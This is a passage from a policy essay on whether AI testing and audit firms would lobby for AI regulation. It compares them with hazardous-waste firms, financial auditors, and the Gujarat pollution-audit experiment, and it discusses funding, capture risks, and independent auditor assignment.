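The same court, the D.C. Circuit, was more sceptical in a second ruling that day, *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), on rules for burning used oil. The judges found it so odd for regulated companies to demand stricter regulation that they asked whether the group had a right to sue. They decided that a firm could not sue merely because lax rules left it with fewer customers, and they warned against acting for interests that "coincide only accidentally" with a law's goals. The EPA had feared, for example, that listing used oil as hazardous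 would lead more people to dump it illegally, so a stricter rule could bring treatment firms more business and still harm the environment. The group was allowed to sue on behalf of a member that bought used oil and sometimes received contaminated loads, but it lost the case.

The group later became the Environmental Technology Council (D.C. Circuit, 1999). The Council joined two environmental groups in challenging an exemption for some fuels made from hazardous waste. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Henderson, 2014), the court struck down the exemption but dismissed the firms' petition because their interest was in selling more treatment services. The environmental groups could sue because some of their members spent time near plants that burned the fuel. By the same reasoning, an AI auditor might be unable to sue an American regulator over weak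 testing rules unless Congress gave it that right. Otherwise, the auditor would need allies whom the rules were meant to protect.

Accountants are the closest match to AI auditors, because they inspect the companies that pay them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, requires many public companies to have an outside auditor report every year on their financial controls. Smaller companies objected to the cost. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found in a small sample that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption from this requirement.

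In 2010, Congress permanently exempted the smallest public companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley auditor attestation requirement. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' trade group, and an association of large investors opposed wider exemptions in *CAQ and CII Oppose Legislative Efforts to Broaden SOX Section 404(b) Exemption* (2011), but Congress widened them in 2012. In 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed keeping the requirement only for companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares, according to Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. The commission estimated that this would exempt about 60 percent of the companies still covered, according to the Center's *ICFR’s role in the public company accountability framework*. The Center again defended the audits in its *Comment Letter to the SEC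 on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), but said it shared the goal of cutting unnecessary costs.

The accountants had a reasonable case. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But those that failed to report and fix weak controls lost $719 million in operating performance, and their share prices were slow to reflect a further $935 million fall in value. These estimates leave out some possible costs of the law. The accounting professor Abigail Allen told Congress that the law had reduced research spending and patents at young companies, according to Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*.

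The accountants were less helpful when a reform threatened their relationships with clients. In 2011 the regulator that Sarbanes-Oxley had created to oversee auditors considered making companies change their audit firm periodically, so that auditors would feel less pressure to keep a client happy. The accountants' professional body opposed the idea, and the House voted 321 to 62 to forbid it, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2013). Bloxham (2013), in *Reining in the audit industry's reality distortion field*, blamed lobbying by the largest audit firms. But opposition extended beyond those firms, and the House Financial Services Committee (2013) noted that 96 percent of more than 600 public comments opposed compulsory rotation. The Senate never passed the ban, but the regulator still did not require rotation.

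### Who has taken sides on AI bills

California's SB 813 would give AI assurance firms a legal role. The first version, from March 2025, offered developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm from a model if a private body chosen by the state's attorney general had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). An analysis for the California Legislature describes a later version, in which a new state commission would designate "independent verification organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Another analysis, for the California Assembly, calls these bodies "effectively super-auditors". ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that the legislature passed the bill in 2026.

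The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that depends on philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, according to its *Open Letter*. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. The main push for this new market came from people who did not expect to earn a living from it. Germany's first feed-in tariff also passed when there was little wind industry to support it, so a better test of whether assurance firms would defend the law would be how they responded if somebody tried to repeal it.

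California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act gave assurance firms less reason to get involved, because neither law requires outside testing. There is little public record of testers or auditors taking a side on either bill. Developers' positions are the best documented among businesses. *AI companies' policy advocacy* (2025) reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI opposed it. Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed the RAISE Act, and Anthropic's policy chief criticised it.

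Federal lobbying reports may not show small lobbying efforts. An organisation with its own lobbyists has to register only if it spends more than about $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and lobbying on state bills falls under separate state rules. Large consultancies do report, but their filings cover issues from tax to government contracts, so the totals are a poor measure of lobbying on AI audits.

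### A small lobby against a rich one

*Regulating AI*, by the economist Callander (2025), describes AI regulation as a race between policymakers, who need time to learn which rules are needed, and an industry that grows more powerful while they learn. According to Callander, an interest group's power depends on how many votes it can deliver, where those voters live, how much public sympathy it has, and how much money it has. Callander applied these measures to AI developers, but they can also be applied to assurance firms.

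Public sympathy is the only political strength AI assurance firms have. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25 percent rated its benefits as high. But the best-known testers employ only dozens of people, mostly around San Francisco and London. The emission-control makers' association lost in 2026 even though it can point to 70,000 jobs spread over nearly every American state.

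U.S. law also bars testers that are charities from supporting or opposing candidates, and it allows lobbying to be only a small part of their work. Under the formula that many charities choose, a charity that spends $5 million a year may use up to $400,000 of that for lobbying. A charity can explain a bill to lawmakers, but it could not run a super PAC like the one that clean energy investors formed after the 2025 repeal.

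AI developers and their investors have no such limits. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, about 20 times what METR sought for one of its main lines of work in 2026. The network's backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta committed tens of millions of dollars to super PACs of its own.

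Most Republicans whom AI industry groups spent money to support in the 2026 general election lost. But a threat can influence lawmakers even if it often fails, as Tom Matzzie argued about clean energy. Assurance firms have no comparable threat to make.

The largest known gift in support of AI safeguards came from a developer, Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour them. Like the carmakers that Kupzok and Nahm described, Anthropic may be a more useful ally than a new industry, but it could also withdraw that support when its business changes.

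Insurers may be an exception to the shortage of money. They are rich and have long lobbied state governments. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests that they could push for stronger safety standards, since safer systems would be easier to insure. But an insurer that excludes AI losses from its policies has less reason to push for those standards. Property insurers' weak record on climate policy is another reason to doubt that insurers would do so.

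### When the customer is the company being audited

A solar company gains when a coal company loses customers, but an AI auditor's customers are the developers it audits. The auditor loses a customer if a developer goes out of business, and it may lose one just by offending it.

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that clean technology can win on price, so even companies that don't care about the climate may buy it, whereas safe AI is unlikely to be cheaper or more useful than unsafe AI. The essay suggests that limits on nuclear weapons may be a better model in this respect. It still draws lessons from climate policy, such as building organisations patiently and winning small victories early, but it doesn't propose creating a new industry to lobby for AI rules. Arguments for or against such a lobby therefore rely on inference from other industries.

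Emission-control makers sell to carmakers and have often wanted stricter rules than carmakers did, which shows that a supplier can disagree with its customers in public. Doing so is riskier for a lone firm with few clients. Suppose a testing company earns $2 million a year from each of five developers, and a bill for mandatory testing would double its income. If the company's public support raised the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point, that support would be worth an average of $100,000 a year to the company. If speaking out also carried a 10 percent risk of losing one client, the expected loss would be $200,000 a year, so the company would keep quiet even though it wanted the bill. A trade association could speak for all the testers at once, which would make it harder for a developer to punish any one of them.

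The kind of rule matters too. This table shows what testers would probably gain or lose, judging by how they are funded rather than by any positions they have taken:

| Rule | Testers paid by developers | Charities that take no payment from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory outside testing | More customers | More secure access to models |
| Disclosure of safety plans | Little change | More information, but no new access |
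| A cap on the power of new models | Less work on new models | Less work, but no direct loss of income |
| A halt to development | Much less work on new models, and perhaps some work checking the halt | The same change in work, but donors could keep paying |

Paid testers would therefore have good reason to defend mandatory testing and to prefer it to strict limits. They might even argue that testing makes limits unnecessary. However, they would not have to oppose a halt if they could earn money enforcing it, for example by inspecting data centres. California's emission rules offer some support for this, because suppliers that also made electric parts accepted the end of most petrol cars. But governments might prefer to do such inspections themselves, as they do for nuclear weapons through an international agency.

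Charities that refuse developers' money are freer to support a cap or a halt, but a developer that disliked their politics could reduce their access to its models without giving a reason. A law that guaranteed access would remove that threat, so these charities might gain more from mandatory testing than firms that already have paying customers. But they would have to risk their current access to campaign for it.

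An acquisition could stop a testing firm from lobbying altogether. If OpenAI had succeeded in buying Goodfire, Goodfire would have been very unlikely to lobby for rules that OpenAI opposed. Purchases by security companies such as Cisco are less of a problem, because those companies can sell their products under stricter rules and already employ lobbyists. But AI testing would be a small part of their business, so they might not put much political effort into it.

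### Costly checks and empty ones

Even a successful lobby for AI rules might defend the wrong ones. The R Street Institute applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because they could sell it illegally on those days. To the institute, AI safety advocates are the sincere Baptists and large AI developers are the bootleggers, because complicated rules burden their smaller rivals more. Firms that sell audits could also be bootleggers, since they would profit from rules that make audits mandatory.

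The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored California's 2024 audit bill, which Gavin Newsom vetoed. Critics pointed out that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. Hendrycks gave up his stake to show that money was not his motive. A personal stake like this gives opponents an easy argument against a bill, whatever the bill's merits.

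The institute prefers private certifiers and insurers that compete for customers. In its view, a certifier that approves unsafe models will lose its reputation and then its business. It cites credit-rating agencies as an example of private firms doing such work, but before the 2008 financial crisis these agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. The banks selling those investments paid for the ratings.

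Other critics worry more that checks will achieve too little. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies can use safety evaluations to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The AI Now Institute's *The storm clouds looming past the state moratorium* warns that weak regulation can make the industry look legitimate while business continues as usual. An assurance firm could profit from either outcome, since it may earn as much from an easy test as from a demanding one.

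*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 expert interviews held in early 2024 about regulatory capture, which it defines as industry influence that produces policy against the public interest. Most of the experts were more concerned about weak or absent rules than about excessive ones. In 15 interviews, experts said that industry influenced policy by shaping which issues were on the agenda. Most did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. The researchers contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The study was about developers and other AI companies, so it gives only indirect evidence on how an audit lobby would behave.

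AI changes quickly, so a test that finds dangerous behaviour in one generation of models may miss it in the next. If a law names the old test, the firms that sell it will have reason to defend it to protect their staff and income, much as ethanol producers had reason to defend their market whatever their fuel did for the climate. Accounting offers a more hopeful precedent. In 2007 the auditors' regulator replaced its first standard for checking financial controls with one that dropped procedures the regulator considered unnecessary. The Center for Audit Quality later cited the resulting savings when defending the audits, which suggests that a lobby may accept cheaper checks if they make the requirement easier to defend.

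### Auditors who don't depend on the companies they check

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy for the customer problem. Factories there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the system for some of the 473 factories in the study. Auditors were assigned to these factories at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. According to the results, published in 2013, auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

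A public body could do the same for AI by charging developers a fee and assigning a tester to each of them. Developers could not then choose the most lenient tester or drop one that published unfavorable results. Under SB 813, a state commission would designate certifiers, which would screen out unqualified ones. But if developers could choose freely among the designated certifiers, they could still pick a lenient one or drop a critical one.

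The Indian results may not fully apply to AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and get a similar reading, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is, so it would be harder to catch a careless tester. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, so there would be few to assign at random. Some also have close ties to particular developers. The public body would need technical staff to judge the work, and Wei and colleagues recommend both independent funding and building that expertise in government.

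Public payment would also give testers less reason to please developers but more reason to lobby for larger fees and more tests, as companies that depend on government contracts often do. Splitting up the decisions could limit this lobbying. A legislature could require testing and guarantee access, while an independent agency chose the tests, set the fees and dropped tests that no longer found anything. Callander also favours giving authority over AI to an independent agency, partly because it would be better protected from political pressure, but warns that industry could capture the agency too.

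Lawmakers could instead give each testing requirement an expiry date, so that somebody has to show it still works. But short deadlines discourage investment, as the American wind credit showed, and testers would struggle to hire specialists for a requirement that might disappear in a year. It would be safer to make the duty to test permanent and let only the specific tests expire.
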